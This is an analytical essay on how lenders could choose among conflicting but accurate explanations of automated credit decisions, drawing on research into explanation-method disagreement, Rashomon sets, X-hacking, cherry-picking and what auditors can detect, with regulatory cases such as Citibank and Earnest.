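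The evidence on model complexity is somewhat better. Disagreement about the neural network was at least as strong as disagreement about logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted factors. Krishna and colleagues argue that a complicated model is harder to imitate with a simple one and its features are harder to separate, so each method makes different errors. But their German Credit models were too inaccurate for any lender to use. The neural network classified about 64% of applicants correctly and the logistic regression about 65%, while predicting the more common outcome for everybody would have been correct for about 70%. For models built from decision trees, which lenders do use, the researchers could compare only LIME with KernelSHAP, because the gradient methods do not apply.

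A later test on German Credit found a similar split between LIME and SHAP. *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) reports that several versions of SHAP picked the same ten most important features, and that LIME's top ten included only six of them. The standard version of the data has 20 features, so two random lists of ten would share five on average. The versions of SHAP sometimes ordered the features differently. KernelSHAP and a version designed for decision trees gave the same rank to seven features.

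*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that a disagreement between explanation methods is informative only if they start from the same reference profile and treat absent features the same way. Vanilla Gradient and KernelSHAP compute different quantities, so "it would be strange if they agreed". The paper recommends checking that both methods explain the same output in the same units before drawing any conclusion.

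*GRANITE* (2026) also uses a narrower definition of disagreement, counting only differences that come from how methods fill in absent features or divide joint effects. It offers a procedure for finding groups of cases where those differences are small. Its worked example shows that using a simple model may not remove them, because a feature that enters the model as a plain weighted term can still get different scores if it is correlated with other features.

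The narrower definitions are useful to an engineer who wants to know whether a disagreement points to a fault. They are less useful to a refused applicant, because a lender can choose between methods that answer different questions as easily as between methods that answer the same one, and she cannot tell from her letter which question the chosen method answers.

### Better agreement on credit models

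The evidence most relevant to lending is also the most favourable. It comes from tests that FinRegLab, an American research organisation, ran with two Stanford economists and summarised in *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023). The team built four models for approving credit cards, ranging from a logistic regression with more than 40 features to a neural network with several hundred. They then applied open-source explanation tools and products from seven companies, including Zest AI, H2O.ai and Fiddler (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, 2023). The project's funders included Mastercard's charitable centre and JPMorgan Chase.

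The researchers tested each tool's accuracy by changing the features it identified as important and recording how far the model's prediction moved. They compared this with the effect of changing random features, or features closely correlated with the ones identified. Changing the features that the best tools picked had a larger effect than either. With the worst tools, the prediction sometimes moved in an unexpected direction, and changing other features had more effect. Many tools based on SHAP did well but some did not, so the method a product uses is a poor guide to its quality.

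The more accurate tools also tended to pick the same features. Some of the disagreement in broad comparisons such as Krishna and colleagues' may therefore come from weak methods. A lender that screened its tools first would have fewer conflicting explanations to choose from. But even the accurate tools did not fully agree, particularly on the complex models. The gap between good and bad tools was also widest on those models, so the choice of tool mattered most where explanations are hardest to check by other means.

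FinRegLab attributes part of the remaining disagreement to overlapping features. A large credit model may contain separate counts of payments 30, 60 and 90 days late. If one tool ranks the 30-day count first and another the 90-day count, their top features differ, although an applicant would see both as the same reason. Merging such features into one category, "delinquency", substantially improved consistency on the complex models. Lenders often do something similar already, translating individual features into a standard set of broader reasons for their letters.

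This is good evidence that raw feature lists exaggerate the disagreement an applicant would notice. But grouping features into broader categories makes it easier for tools to agree and gives her less information. If every feature from a credit report became "credit history", almost all tools would agree and she would learn nothing about what to fix. Someone also has to choose the categories, and as the Wells Fargo illustration showed, merging features can change which reasons appear in the letter.

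The accuracy test also has limits. Tools score well on it when changing the features they select moves the prediction, a criterion similar to comprehensiveness, and tools that pass the same test are likely to resemble one another. Other tests of faithfulness can rank different explanations higher. FinRegLab found that no tool was best for every regulatory task, so a lender could still have a respectable reason for using either of two tools that disagree.

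### Counterfactual methods

A counterfactual usually mentions only a few features, which makes it easier for a provider to hide one. Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2024), in *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations*, measured how much freedom a provider gains by switching between programs that generate counterfactuals. They ran ten such programs on 40 datasets, with two models per dataset and 200 cases per model. They also ran SHAP and Anchors, the latter of which gives a rule under which the decision would stay the same, for a total of 192,000 explanations.

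Their first measure, relative feature exclusion, is the percentage of features missing from at least one explanation, which a provider could therefore avoid mentioning. Their second, relative feature span, is the percentage that appear in at least one explanation, which a provider could therefore mention. Suppose a model has ten features, and two programs each produce an explanation listing what an applicant should change. One lists her income and loan size, and the other lists her income and time in her job. Only income appears in both, so exclusion is 90%. Three features appear in at least one, so span is 30%.

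The ranges below cover the averages for the two types of model, a random forest (a collection of decision trees) and a neural network.

| Methods available to the provider | Features it could leave out | Features it could bring in |
|---|---|---|
| Four programs that mainly seek small or few changes | 97.0–97.8% | 35.6–37.4% |
| Six programs that also seek realistic results | 98.4–98.6% | 57.5–59.2% |
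| All ten programs | 99.6% | 62.1–63.3% |
| All ten, plus SHAP and Anchors | 99.8–99.9% | 72.8–73.9% |

The percentages in the first column are high partly because any short explanation leaves out most features. One program in the study changed only about 15% of the features on average, so it alone would score about 85%. The percentages also average over all features, most of which a provider has no reason to hide. A feature that dominates a decision is the hardest to avoid and may be the one that matters. On a diabetes dataset with eight features, the random forest's average was 98%, or about one unavoidable feature for every six patients. On German Credit, however, the average for all ten programs was 100% after rounding. A lender with those programs could have kept almost any feature, including a sensitive one, out of almost any applicant's explanation.

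The figures for bringing features into an explanation are more likely to exaggerate the provider's options. Goethals and colleagues show the explanations that eight programs produced for one refused applicant in an Australian credit dataset; a ninth program found none. One program changed only whether she had a bank account, and another changed only her other investments. Each would make a short, believable letter, and the two letters would have no reason in common. A third program changed all 14 features, including sex and age. Goethals and colleagues conclude that the provider could include any feature by switching programs, which is true, but for some features it would have to send a letter based on that third explanation.

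Brughmans and colleagues found that the type of program affected the results more than the type of model did. Two closely related programs, one designed to find small changes and the other to find few changes, mostly picked the same features. But DiCE, which is also designed to find small changes, picked many features that those two did not. The pattern of disagreement was nearly identical for the random forest and the neural network, and disagreement was only weakly related to the number of features. Neither model was simple, so these results do not contradict Krishna and colleagues' finding about logistic regression.

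Brughmans and colleagues also suggest that counterfactual methods may disagree more than attribution methods do. This may well be true, but the figures they cite do not establish it. They cite the 100% feature agreement that Krishna and colleagues reported for the top seven features on COMPAS, but that dataset has only seven features, so any two lists of seven must match. The lowest figure they cite for the top five, 79%, is not far above the 71% expected by chance.

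### How practitioners choose

Krishna and colleagues also asked 25 people which explanation they would rely on when two conflicted. Thirteen were academic researchers and 12 worked in industry, and about half had taken part in the earlier interviews. Each saw five pairs of explanations for defendants whom a model had rated as high-risk. In 68% of their answers, they said the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. Because the researchers picked the cases, this figure doesn't show how often methods disagree in practice. Their paper describes the selection inconsistently, saying in one place that they chose cases with high disagreement and in another that they chose those with the highest rank correlation.

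Participants chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it, but chose Gradient × Input only 7% of the time. In 38% of cases they picked neither and answered "it depends", sometimes because they wanted more information or would have asked an expert.

Participants' reasons for choosing mostly concerned the method's reputation or the result's plausibility. About a third of the reasons were about the theory behind a method or how recently it was published. Another 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Some participants preferred KernelSHAP because they knew it better. These reasons about the method are weak grounds for trusting a particular explanation, but at least they don't depend on its content.

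A further 32% of the reasons were that one explanation fitted the participant's intuition better. These participants chose an explanation for its content after seeing it, as an explainer shopper does, but they weren't shopping because they had nothing to gain from the choice. Choosing by intuition can still hide a model's faults, because an explanation that reveals strange behaviour will look less plausible than one that doesn't. One participant noticed that Gradient × Input had marked only age and race as important, and thought this might be a sign of bias in the data. Someone choosing by intuition could have rejected that explanation as a bad one.

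When the researchers then asked about everyday work, 14 of the 19 people who answered had met disagreements between methods. Seven of them relied on personal rules of thumb, such as using a favourite method or the one with the best-documented software. Five had no clear way of deciding, and only two proposed to measure which explanation was more faithful. The paper's much-quoted figure of 86%, the share who used ad hoc rules or were unsure, therefore represents 12 people.

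The group is too small to show how lenders in general behave, and none of the tasks involved writing to a refused applicant. If analysts settled on a favourite method and its settings beforehand, always using it would leave them less room for shopping than judging each case on its merits. But most of the data scientists in the first set of interviews routinely ran several methods. An analyst who does this can see the alternatives when she decides which explanation to report, and few of the people in the second study had a rule that would stop them from choosing the one they liked.

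## Equally accurate models that give different reasons

A lender can also keep the same explanation method and settings and choose among models that predict default about equally well but rely on different factors.

### The Rashomon set

Researchers call the existence of such near-equal models the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which several witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The statistician Leo Breiman introduced the term to predictive modelling in 2001, according to *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025). The Rashomon set contains all models whose accuracy lies within a stated tolerance of the best one. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, define it as

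R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L* + ε }

F is the family of models being considered, L(f) is the error rate of model f on data held back from training, L* is the lowest error rate in the family, and ε is the tolerance. If the best model misjudges 20% of applicants and ε is one percentage point, the set contains every model that misjudges 21% or fewer. Nobody can list all such models for a complicated family. As Heilmann, Corbucci and Cerrato (2026) explain in *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning*, researchers usually train a limited number and keep those that qualify, so they may miss other good models.

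Models with nearly equal accuracy are common partly because lenders have limited data. Suppose two models disagree on 100 of 1,000 test applicants, and the first is right on 53 and the second on the other 47. The first is 0.6 percentage points more accurate, but 100 tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly more than half the time, so the test gives the lender little reason to prefer either model.

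Noise makes good models harder to tell apart, and repayment is noisy because it depends on illnesses and job losses that no application form records. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) describes the Rashomon effect as common in noisy tasks such as predicting reoffending. *Why are there many equally good models?* (2026) notes that the part of the effect due to small samples and noise shrinks as the sample grows. But even with unlimited data, some models would be slightly worse than the best and still within the tolerance.

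The size of the set depends heavily on that tolerance. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) shows that the size is roughly Bᴺ for a large number of records, N. B rises with the tolerance and reaches 2 when every possible combination of yes-or-no decisions qualifies. With 1,000 records, raising the tolerance enough to move B from 1.01 to 1.02 would increase the size from about 21,000 to about 400 million. The formula counts combinations of decisions, so it does not measure how many different reasons the models could give.

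### Different decisions and different reasons

Two nearly equally accurate models may make different decisions about the same applicant, which is called predictive multiplicity. They may also both reject her but for different reasons, which is called explanation multiplicity.

*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) describes two measures of predictive multiplicity, using bail decisions as the example. Ambiguity is the number of people whose decision could change if the court replaced its current model with another model in the set. Discrepancy is the largest number of decisions that any single replacement would change. If there were only two alternative models, and one reversed the decisions for six defendants and the other for five different defendants, ambiguity would be 11 and discrepancy would be 6.

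Both measures can be zero while the reasons vary widely. Suppose every applicant in a lender's data is as many units above or below average in late payments as in credit use. One model adds 4 risk points for each unit of late payments, a second adds 4 for each unit of credit use, and a third adds 2 for each unit of either. Each applicant gets the same score from all three models. For an applicant who is 2 units above average on both factors, SHAP attributes 8 points to late payments under the first model, 8 to credit use under the second, and 4 to each under the third. The lender could give either factor as the main reason without changing any decision.

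The number of near-equal models is a poor guide to how much they differ in their predictions or important features. Apicella and colleagues trained neural networks in groups of 100, changing one source of randomness at a time. On three tabular datasets, changing the networks' random starting weights generally produced the fewest near-equal models, but those models differed most in both predictions and important features. Changing the order of the training data produced more near-equal models, which differed less. The datasets covered spoken letters, handwritten digits and waveforms, not lending.

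### Credit and insurance models

Brunet, Anderson and Zemel (2022), in *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, measured both kinds of multiplicity on three public datasets, two on credit (with missed card payments and serious delinquency as the outcomes) and one on car insurance claims. For each dataset, they trained 408 combinations of model type and settings three times each, using logistic regression and two kinds of neural network.

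This gave them 1,224 models per dataset. They ranked the models by AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen bad risk a higher risk score than a randomly chosen good one, and kept the top 36. They also trained the best combination 100 times, changing only the random seed. They checked on separate data that no model in either group performed unusually badly.

Keeping the top 3% doesn't guarantee that the models' accuracy falls within a particular tolerance, so the 36 models are only approximately a Rashomon set. The gap in accuracy can still be very small. Brunet and colleagues kept the top 3% of 200 networks in a demonstration on artificial data, and the accuracy of the networks they kept ranged from 93.3% to 93.6%.

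They then computed Shapley shares for 1,000 people per dataset, using the same random samples for every model so that sampling noise could not cause disagreements. The table shows how often two models disagreed about the same person when the reference was a sample of 100 people from the training data.

| Models compared | Card payments | Serious delinquency | Insurance claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 36: different top three | 79.4% | 59.9% | 76.6% |
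| New seed only: different top three | 51.1% | 35.6% | 43.4% |
| Top 36: a top-three factor reversed direction | 36.5% | 11.1% | 13.0% |
| New seed only: a top-three factor reversed direction | 2.3% | 2.4% | 0.2% |

Using the average applicant as the reference profile raised every figure in the first two rows. The measure behind those rows is strict, though. Two explanations count as different if their third and fourth factors swap places, or if they name repayment records from different months, even though a refusal letter might merge those records into one reason.

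Reversals of direction are harder to dismiss, because a factor that raised an applicant's risk under one model reduced it under the other. Brunet and colleagues analysed how this can happen in a linear model. The weight on a factor can move some distance from its best value before the model's error exceeds the tolerance. If that range includes zero, the factor counts against an applicant under some models in the set and in her favour under others. For a factor unrelated to the rest, the range extends this far on either side of the best weight:

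√( ε / (v + α) )

Here v is the factor's average squared value and α is a penalty that discourages large weights. With ε at 0.01, v at 1 and a negligible penalty, the weight can move by up to 0.1. If a second factor of the same scale has a correlation of 0.9 with the first, the weight can move by up to 0.23. A best weight of 0.2 could therefore change sign in the second case but not in the first.

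A lender can't tell from the models' scores whether their reasons will agree. On the card and insurance data, Brunet and colleagues found almost no correlation between how much the models' scores for a person varied and how well the models' explanations matched. On the delinquency data, explanations tended to match less well where scores varied more, but the link was weak to moderate.

These experiments did not include decision trees. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared four tree-based models and logistic regression on 24 datasets, using only cases where all five models made the same prediction. In 76.8% of comparisons, the two models had at least one different factor in their top three. The average rank correlation was 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and logistic regression.

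In one example, two types of model made the same predictions about people's incomes from American census data. Explanations of XGBoost, a widely used tree-based program, consistently ranked marital status, family relationship and occupation highest, while those of logistic regression ranked education, sex and age highest. Someone checking for sex discrimination would see a warning sign only in the logistic regression explanation.

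These results probably overstate a lender's freedom. Logistic regression averaged 79.2% accuracy, compared with 81.8–82.7% for the tree-based models, so a tolerance of one or two percentage points would often exclude it. Thackshanaramana also used different versions of SHAP for the two types of model, which may account for some of the disagreement. With LIME instead of SHAP on five datasets, the gap in agreement between same-type and mixed pairs was 0.08, compared with 0.26 in the main study. Thackshanaramana attributes the smaller gap to LIME's use of linear approximations.

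XGBoost models trained on the same data with different seeds gave identical rankings, as expected, because XGBoost makes no random choices under its default settings. A lender using those settings could not get new reasons just by changing the seed, though it could with the neural networks Brunet and colleagues tested.

### Choosing a model for its explanation

Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *X-Hacking*, studied what someone could achieve by deliberately choosing among models. The name refers to p-hacking, in which a researcher tries many statistical analyses and reports only those with a significant result. In X-hacking, a form of explainer shopping, the firm chooses a model that is accurate enough to defend because its explanation is convenient.

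Sharma and colleagues trained a random forest with default settings on each of 23 datasets as a baseline and identified its most important feature. They then used an automated program to build other models, kept those more accurate than the baseline, and calculated the share in which that feature was no longer among the top three. In about a third of the datasets, they found no such model in the time available. In a similar share of datasets, the feature was outside the top three in nearly all the more accurate models.

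A firm has the most freedom when the better models are divided on how to rank the feature, because it could then defend either kind. A high share does not necessarily mean more freedom. If nearly all the better models rank the feature lower, a firm that chose purely on accuracy would probably end up with one of them anyway. "More accurate than the baseline" is a looser condition than belonging to the Rashomon set. If the random forest was right 80% of the time and the best model 90%, a model that was right 81% of the time would meet the looser condition.

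A feature can also stay important while its apparent effect changes. On a heart disease dataset, the baseline's top three features mostly kept their importance. But among the models that beat the baseline, some associated greater height, an important feature, with higher risk and others with lower risk. An analyst could report whichever direction supported a preferred conclusion.

Such changes are possible mainly when several features carry much the same information. In simulations, Sharma and colleagues could shift importance between two overlapping features without losing accuracy, but they could shift less of it as they added noise that made the two less alike. They conclude that if all features were independent, nobody could manipulate SHAP values in this way without changing the model's accuracy. The linear analysis by Brunet and colleagues shows that tolerating a small difference in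 accuracy allows slightly more change, because an independent feature's weight can then switch sign if it is close to zero. A feature with so little weight would rarely appear in a refusal letter.

Because credit files contain redundant information, a lender could probably replace one measure of late payment with another with little loss of accuracy. Removing late payment from its letters entirely would be much harder if nothing else in the file predicted default equally well. Sharma and colleagues present no evidence that anyone has used X-hacking in practice.

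### A measure of hackability

Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026), in *Equally Good, Yet Different*, propose a score for how much room a set of near-equal models leaves for X-hacking. For each feature, they calculate the share of models that rank it among their k most important. They then take the highest share and subtract it from 1:

XHack = 1 − max over features of (models with the feature in their top k ÷ all near-equal models)

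The table applies this to two imaginary sets of ten models, with five features and k = 3. Each number is how many of the ten models in that set rank the feature in their top three.

| Feature | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 7 | 10 |
| Use of available credit | 6 | 5 |
| Length of credit history | 6 | 5 |
| Income | 6 | 5 |
| Recent inquiries | 5 | 5 |
| **XHack** | **1 − 7/10 = 0.3** | **1 − 10/10 = 0** |

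A score of 0 shows only that all the models share at least one top feature. Woźnica and colleagues interpret it as leaving no room for manipulation, but the second set is a counterexample. Five of its models could have missed payments, use of credit and credit history as their top three features, while the other five have missed payments, income and inquiries. A lender choosing between these groups would change two of the three main reasons. If missed payments ranked third in all ten models, the leading reason could also change.

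The upper end of the scale is misleading too, because the score can't exceed 1 − k/p, where p is the number of features. Every model has k features in its top k, so at least one feature must appear in the top k of at least k/p of the models. In this example the maximum is 0.4, so the first set's score of 0.3 is high even though it looks modest. With 50 features, the maximum would be 0.94. Scores from datasets with different numbers of features are therefore not directly comparable, although one can still compare two sets of models built from the same data.

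Woźnica and colleagues made that kind of comparison on 28 datasets, using AutoGluon and H2O, two packages that build and rank models automatically. AutoGluon produced more near-equal models, but at small tolerances its scores were close to 0 for most datasets. H2O produced fewer, and its scores were higher and more varied. Scores for both packages rose as the tolerance widened, but the gap remained. This fits Apicella and colleagues' finding that a smaller set can contain more disagreement.

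Woźnica and colleagues conclude that H2O's users face a considerably higher risk of X-hacking. They acknowledge that the cause is uncertain, since they limited H2O to 20 models because it ran out of memory, and they measured feature importance differently for the two packages. For AutoGluon they always shuffled a feature's values and measured the loss in performance, while for H2O the method depended on the type of model. Some of the extra disagreement among H2O's models may therefore come from the different ways of measuring importance.

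The study's widest tolerances also admit models that are hard to call equally good. AutoGluon's best models averaged an AUROC of 0.86, so a 25% tolerance would admit a model with an AUROC of 0.64, when random guessing gives 0.5. A lender would struggle to defend such a model on performance.

Sharma and colleagues' feature rankings, like those of Woźnica and colleagues, describe importance across many cases. Even if a lender chooses a model because it rarely relies on an awkward feature, that feature could still be the main reason for a particular applicant's decision. X-hacking is therefore better suited to changing the general pattern of reasons across a lender's letters than to controlling the reasons in any one letter.

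### Limits for a regulated firm

A lender can change its explanation method for a single letter, but changing its model affects every later applicant. When Brunet and colleagues set the threshold to accept half of all applicants, two models with nearly equal performance disagreed on 4.35–12.7% of decisions, depending on the dataset and group of models. For a lender with 100,000 applications a year, that would be 4,350 to 12,700 different decisions. About half would be approvals of people the old model would have refused, so a lender that switched models to get more convenient reasons would also take on new risks.

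Replacing a model also means testing it, connecting it to the lender's other systems and getting internal approval. Few firms would do this to improve one letter, but it might be worthwhile if it removed an embarrassing reason from thousands of letters.

Validation records, which come from the testing a firm does before it puts a model into service, create another obstacle. If the lender keeps results for all its candidate models, an examiner can see when it rejected a more accurate one and ask why. The examiner would learn much less from accuracy records if the chosen model performed as well as the alternatives, which is the situation X-hacking exploits. The examiner would also need to know which explanations the lender compared before choosing.

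The same records could help an applicant whom another candidate model would have approved. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) argues that disagreement among equally good models gives a person grounds to contest a decision, unless the decision-maker has good reason to think its own model is better. The applicant could use this argument if she learned of the other model. It would not help someone whom every candidate model would have refused, even if the reasons differed from model to model.

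These obstacles are smallest before the lender's first model goes into service. The lender has already paid to develop several candidates and has to choose one anyway, and no applicant has yet received a decision. If two perform equally well, the lender can choose the one whose reasons are more convenient at almost no extra cost.

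## Selecting a favourable explanation and whether an auditor can detect it

When several explanations of a decision are accurate, a provider may choose one to avoid liability, promote its own beliefs or raise profit. These three groups of motives come from Goethals and colleagues, whose examples are all hypothetical.

### Motives for choosing

The liability motive that researchers have studied most is hiding discrimination, or fairwashing. The fictional lender Bob did this when he did not tell Alice that she would have got the loan if she were a man. A lender could do it without comparing explanations for each letter, because the counterfactual program DiCE lets its user list the features an explanation may change. Leaving sex and age off the list keeps them out of every letter. An honest lender might also leave them off, because nobody can act on advice to be younger, but counterfactuals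 that change these features can be valuable evidence of discrimination.

The maker of a self-driving car could also try to limit its liability for a crash by choosing an explanation that points to human error or outside conditions rather than to a design flaw.

A provider with strong beliefs might use explanations as propaganda. Goethals and colleagues imagine an organisation that wants stricter immigration rules and has a model predicting how well immigrants will integrate. It could publicise the influence of language skills and employment, and say little about government support, which also affects the predictions. A provider could also express a prejudice through its explanations even if its model's decisions are not discriminatory. It could give the applicants it likes advice they can easily follow, such as borrowing slightly less, and tell the others to raise their incomes enormously.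 An auditor who checked only the decisions would not detect this discrimination.

A company can profit from its choice of explanation through advertising as well as direct sales. A recruiter could tell a job-seeker that knowing the programming language Python would have got her an interview, and show her a paid advertisement for a Python course. A hospital might prefer explanations that favour expensive treatments, and an insurer might prefer the opposite. An online platform could try to keep people on the site by giving each user the explanation that best fits their existing opinions.

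Some providers might select explanations with good intentions, for example to avoid repeating a harmful stereotype. Goethals and colleagues doubt that unregulated firms should have the authority to make that decision.

Liability is probably the strongest of these motives for a lender. It is also a reason to select a true explanation instead of inventing a false one, because an examiner could expose the false one.

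### Evidence from real firms

No enforcement action, lawsuit or field study appears to have shown a firm comparing accurate explanations of an automated decision and sending the one that suited the firm. The closest documented cases involve reasons that were false, careless or unchecked.

The clearest example concerns Citibank. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, found that from 2015 to 2021 the bank's staff often refused credit cards to people they took to be Armenian because their surnames ended in "-ian" or "-yan". The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2023) quotes a message in which an employee who was refusing such an applicant asked a colleague to "gimme some reasons I can use". The colleague suggested several. Citibank agreed to pay $26 million without admitting or denying the findings. The CFPB has since ended the order, as the ABA Banking Journal (2025) reported.

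The employee was looking for a reason to give, but this was not an example of explainer shopping. People made these decisions by hand, so there was no model output to explain, and the CFPB considered the reasons pretexts. The case does show that staff at a large bank were willing to choose a refusal reason because it was convenient.

Massachusetts settled a case against Earnest, an American student-loan company, for $2.5 million in July 2025, according to DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025). The Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance* alleges that employees who refused applicants manually had to choose a reason from a drop-down menu. Earnest's models used educational factors such as the default rate among borrowers from the applicant's college, but some versions of the menu omitted some of these factors. If the real reason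 was missing, the employee chose another. According to the document, Earnest later used a model to generate reasons automatically. When this model failed to produce a specific reason, an employee had to work out why the lending model had refused the applicant, without being able to see how the lending model had reached its result.

Earnest denied the allegations. The Attorney General also alleged that using the college default rate disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants, so leaving the rate off the menu would have kept an awkward factor out of the letters. But the Attorney General did not allege that Earnest designed the menu for that purpose.

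The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025) reports a more general weakness at car-loan companies whose models sometimes used more than a thousand variables. Examiners found that the companies had not checked whether their procedures for choosing refusal reasons gave accurate results. Without such checks, staff are free to choose convenient reasons, but the examiners did not report that anyone had.

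These cases do not show how common explainer shopping is. The lack of a proven case is only weak evidence that the practice is rare, because a refused applicant sees one letter and has no reason to suspect that others existed.

### A definition of cherry-picking

To study whether an auditor could catch a provider, Hinns and colleagues first define what the auditor is looking for. They start from the explanation specification, which is the full recipe behind an explanation: the model, data, method, settings, random seeds and the rule for picking among candidates. For an applicant x, the recipe produces a set of admissible explanations:

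E(x) = { a(f, x) : f in F, a in A }

F is the set of models the provider considers, and A is the set of explanation methods. The term a(f, x) is the counterfactual that method a produces for this applicant under model f. Each random seed counts as a separate method, so one model and one program run with ten seeds give up to ten admissible explanations.

The provider's selection rule takes the form of a utility function, u(x, e), which gives each candidate explanation e a score. A rule that favours simple explanations, for example, gives higher scores to those that change fewer features. The provider ranks the candidates by score and settles ties by a fixed convention, such as taking the first one found. An explanation is cherry-picked if

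rank(e) > 1

Cherry-picking, as defined here, does not depend on motive. A lender that skips its top-ranked explanation because the applicant could follow the second more easily has cherry-picked, although it has not shopped. The definition also works only if the provider chose a sound rule without regard to the results. If a lender's actual rule is "never mention gender", a letter that avoids gender ranks first, so the lender has not cherry-picked by its own standard, and the dispute is then about the rule rather than the letter.

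### Five explanations and two rules

Hinns and colleagues illustrate the problem with a 30-year-old woman who has a temporary job and an income of €25,000. A model refuses her a loan. The provider has five counterfactuals, each describing an applicant the model would approve.

| Candidate | Income | Gender | Job | Age | Features changed | Rank by changes | Scaled distance | Rank by distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
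| 1 | €28,000 | Male | Temporary | 30 | 2 | 1 | 1.044 | 2 |
| 2 | €30,000 | Female | Permanent | 35 | 3 | 2 | 1.500 | 4 |
| 3 | €26,000 | Female | Permanent | 31 | 3 | 3 | 1.025 | 1 |
| 4 | €35,000 | Male | Temporary | 32 | 3 | 4 | 1.470 | 3 |
| 5 | €30,000 | Male | Permanent | 35 | 4 | 5 | 1.803 | 5 |

Suppose the provider's rule is to choose the candidate that changes the fewest features, with ties going to the lower-numbered candidate. Candidate 1 ranks first, but it would reveal that the model treats men and women differently. A provider that sends candidate 3 to hide this is cherry-picking.

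It can hide the fact by claiming to use a different rule. Another common way to rank counterfactuals is by their distance from the applicant's real record. To make the features comparable, the provider rescales income so that the range in the table, from €25,000 to €35,000, runs from 0 to 1, and does the same for ages 30 to 35. A change of gender or job type counts as 1. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes:

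Candidate 1: √(0.3² + 1²) = 1.044

Candidate 3: √(0.1² + 1² + 0.2²) = 1.025

Candidate 3 is slightly closer, so it now ranks first. The provider can send this explanation, tell an auditor that it ranks explanations by distance, and invite her to check the arithmetic. Hinns and colleagues call this omittance, which means hiding alternatives the provider tried, or its real selection rule, so that the reported explanation looks properly chosen.

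An auditor would struggle to object to the distance rule itself, because an honest provider might well prefer it. Counting the changes leaves three of the five candidates tied, while distance gives each a different score.

The provider can also influence the ranking through the rescaling, because its ranges come from the list of candidates. Suppose the provider adds a sixth candidate with an income of €45,000, a permanent job and no change in age or gender. The income range doubles, which halves every rescaled change in income. Candidate 1's distance falls to 1.011 and candidate 3's to 1.021, so the explanation that mentions gender ranks first again. The sixth candidate is far behind, at 1.414. A provider could therefore change which explanation ranks first by including or leaving out one that it would never send.

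### What an auditor can find with full access

An auditor sees only the specification the provider states, which may differ from the one the provider used. In the best case, the provider hands over the model, code, settings, seeds and selection rule, and the auditor can rerun the whole procedure.

Hinns and colleagues tested this case on Adult, a standard dataset of American census records, using a random forest model. They generated explanations with a version of DiCE that replaces one feature of a person's record with a value from someone else's, then tries two features, then three, and stops at the first combination that changes the prediction. They ran it with ten random seeds, which gave ten explanations per person.

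In their scenario, Bob wants to keep sex, relationship and marital status out of his explanations, but tells Alice, now an auditor, that he always picks the candidate with the smallest distance. Alice reruns the procedure for ten people and finds that some of Bob's explanations were not the closest available. She can show that Bob broke his stated rule because the rule separates the candidates well enough.

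Bob is harder to catch if he says he picks the explanation with the fewest changes. For the same ten people, every explanation he chose changes as few features as any alternative, so Alice finds no discrepancy. Because the number of changes is a small whole number, ties are common, and Bob can usually find an equally short explanation that avoids the three features. When Hinns and colleagues extended the audit to 100 people, they found eight for whom Bob had passed over a shorter explanation.

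The ten-person audit failed partly because it was small. If 8% of a lender's letters contained such a discrepancy, an auditor who checked ten at random would find none 43% of the time. Checking 36 would give her a 95% chance of finding at least one. A few discrepancies might be software errors, but she could look at what the skipped explanations had in common. If they all involved sex, relationship or marital status, a software error would be hard to believe.

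A larger sample does not help against a provider that has hidden part of its procedure. Suppose Bob tries 50 seeds and discloses only the ten whose results he likes, or looks at the explanations before picking a rule that favours the ones he wants. Alice can rerun everything he gives her and reproduce every letter. This shows that his stated procedure could have produced them, but not that he tried nothing else.

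Auditors have the same difficulty detecting selection among models. Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Multiplicity*, consider a firm that trains many ordinary models and keeps the one whose decisions it prefers. Even an auditor with the training data and code will find nothing wrong, because running the code produces the chosen model. They conclude that the auditor could identify the selection only if the firm had registered beforehand how it would search among models. Their study concerns decisions, but a firm can leave discarded explanations out of its files as easily as discarded models.

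### When seeds or other details are missing

Auditors often don't have the full procedure. A lender might share its code but not its random seeds, or let the auditor query its model without giving her a copy. She then has to judge whether the reported explanations look like ordinary results of the method.

Hinns and colleagues tested whether standard quality measures could help the auditor. They ran DiCE with 50 different seeds for the model and 50 for the explanation program. They did each run twice, once with all features available and once with sensitive features excluded, and averaged the number of changed features over the same 500 people.

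In 25 of the 100 pairs, the run with some features excluded changed fewer features on average. This couldn't happen if DiCE searched every possibility, but it stops at the first explanation that works, so removing some options can lead it to a short one sooner. Scores for the counterfactuals' distance and realism also varied considerably with the seed. Switching to another version of DiCE made more difference than changing the seed, and DiCE's seed made more difference than the model's.

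The restriction lengthened explanations in most pairs, so an auditor who could make all 200 runs would probably notice its effect. But a real provider gives her only one set of explanations, which she has to compare with the wide range of results an honest provider could produce. Neither a quality score within that range nor a poor one proves whether the provider selected explanations in its own favour.

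An auditor might learn more from which features the explanations mention. In the restricted runs, none of the 500 explanations can involve a sensitive feature. If unrestricted explanations would mention one for even 1% of people, the chance of finding none among 500 would be less than 1 in 100. An auditor who knows the method and can query the model could estimate that percentage and infer that those features had been excluded. Hinns and colleagues compared quality scores, so their results do not rule out this kind of check. The check would not reveal the reason for the exclusion, however, and the provider could reply that it leaves out features applicants cannot change.

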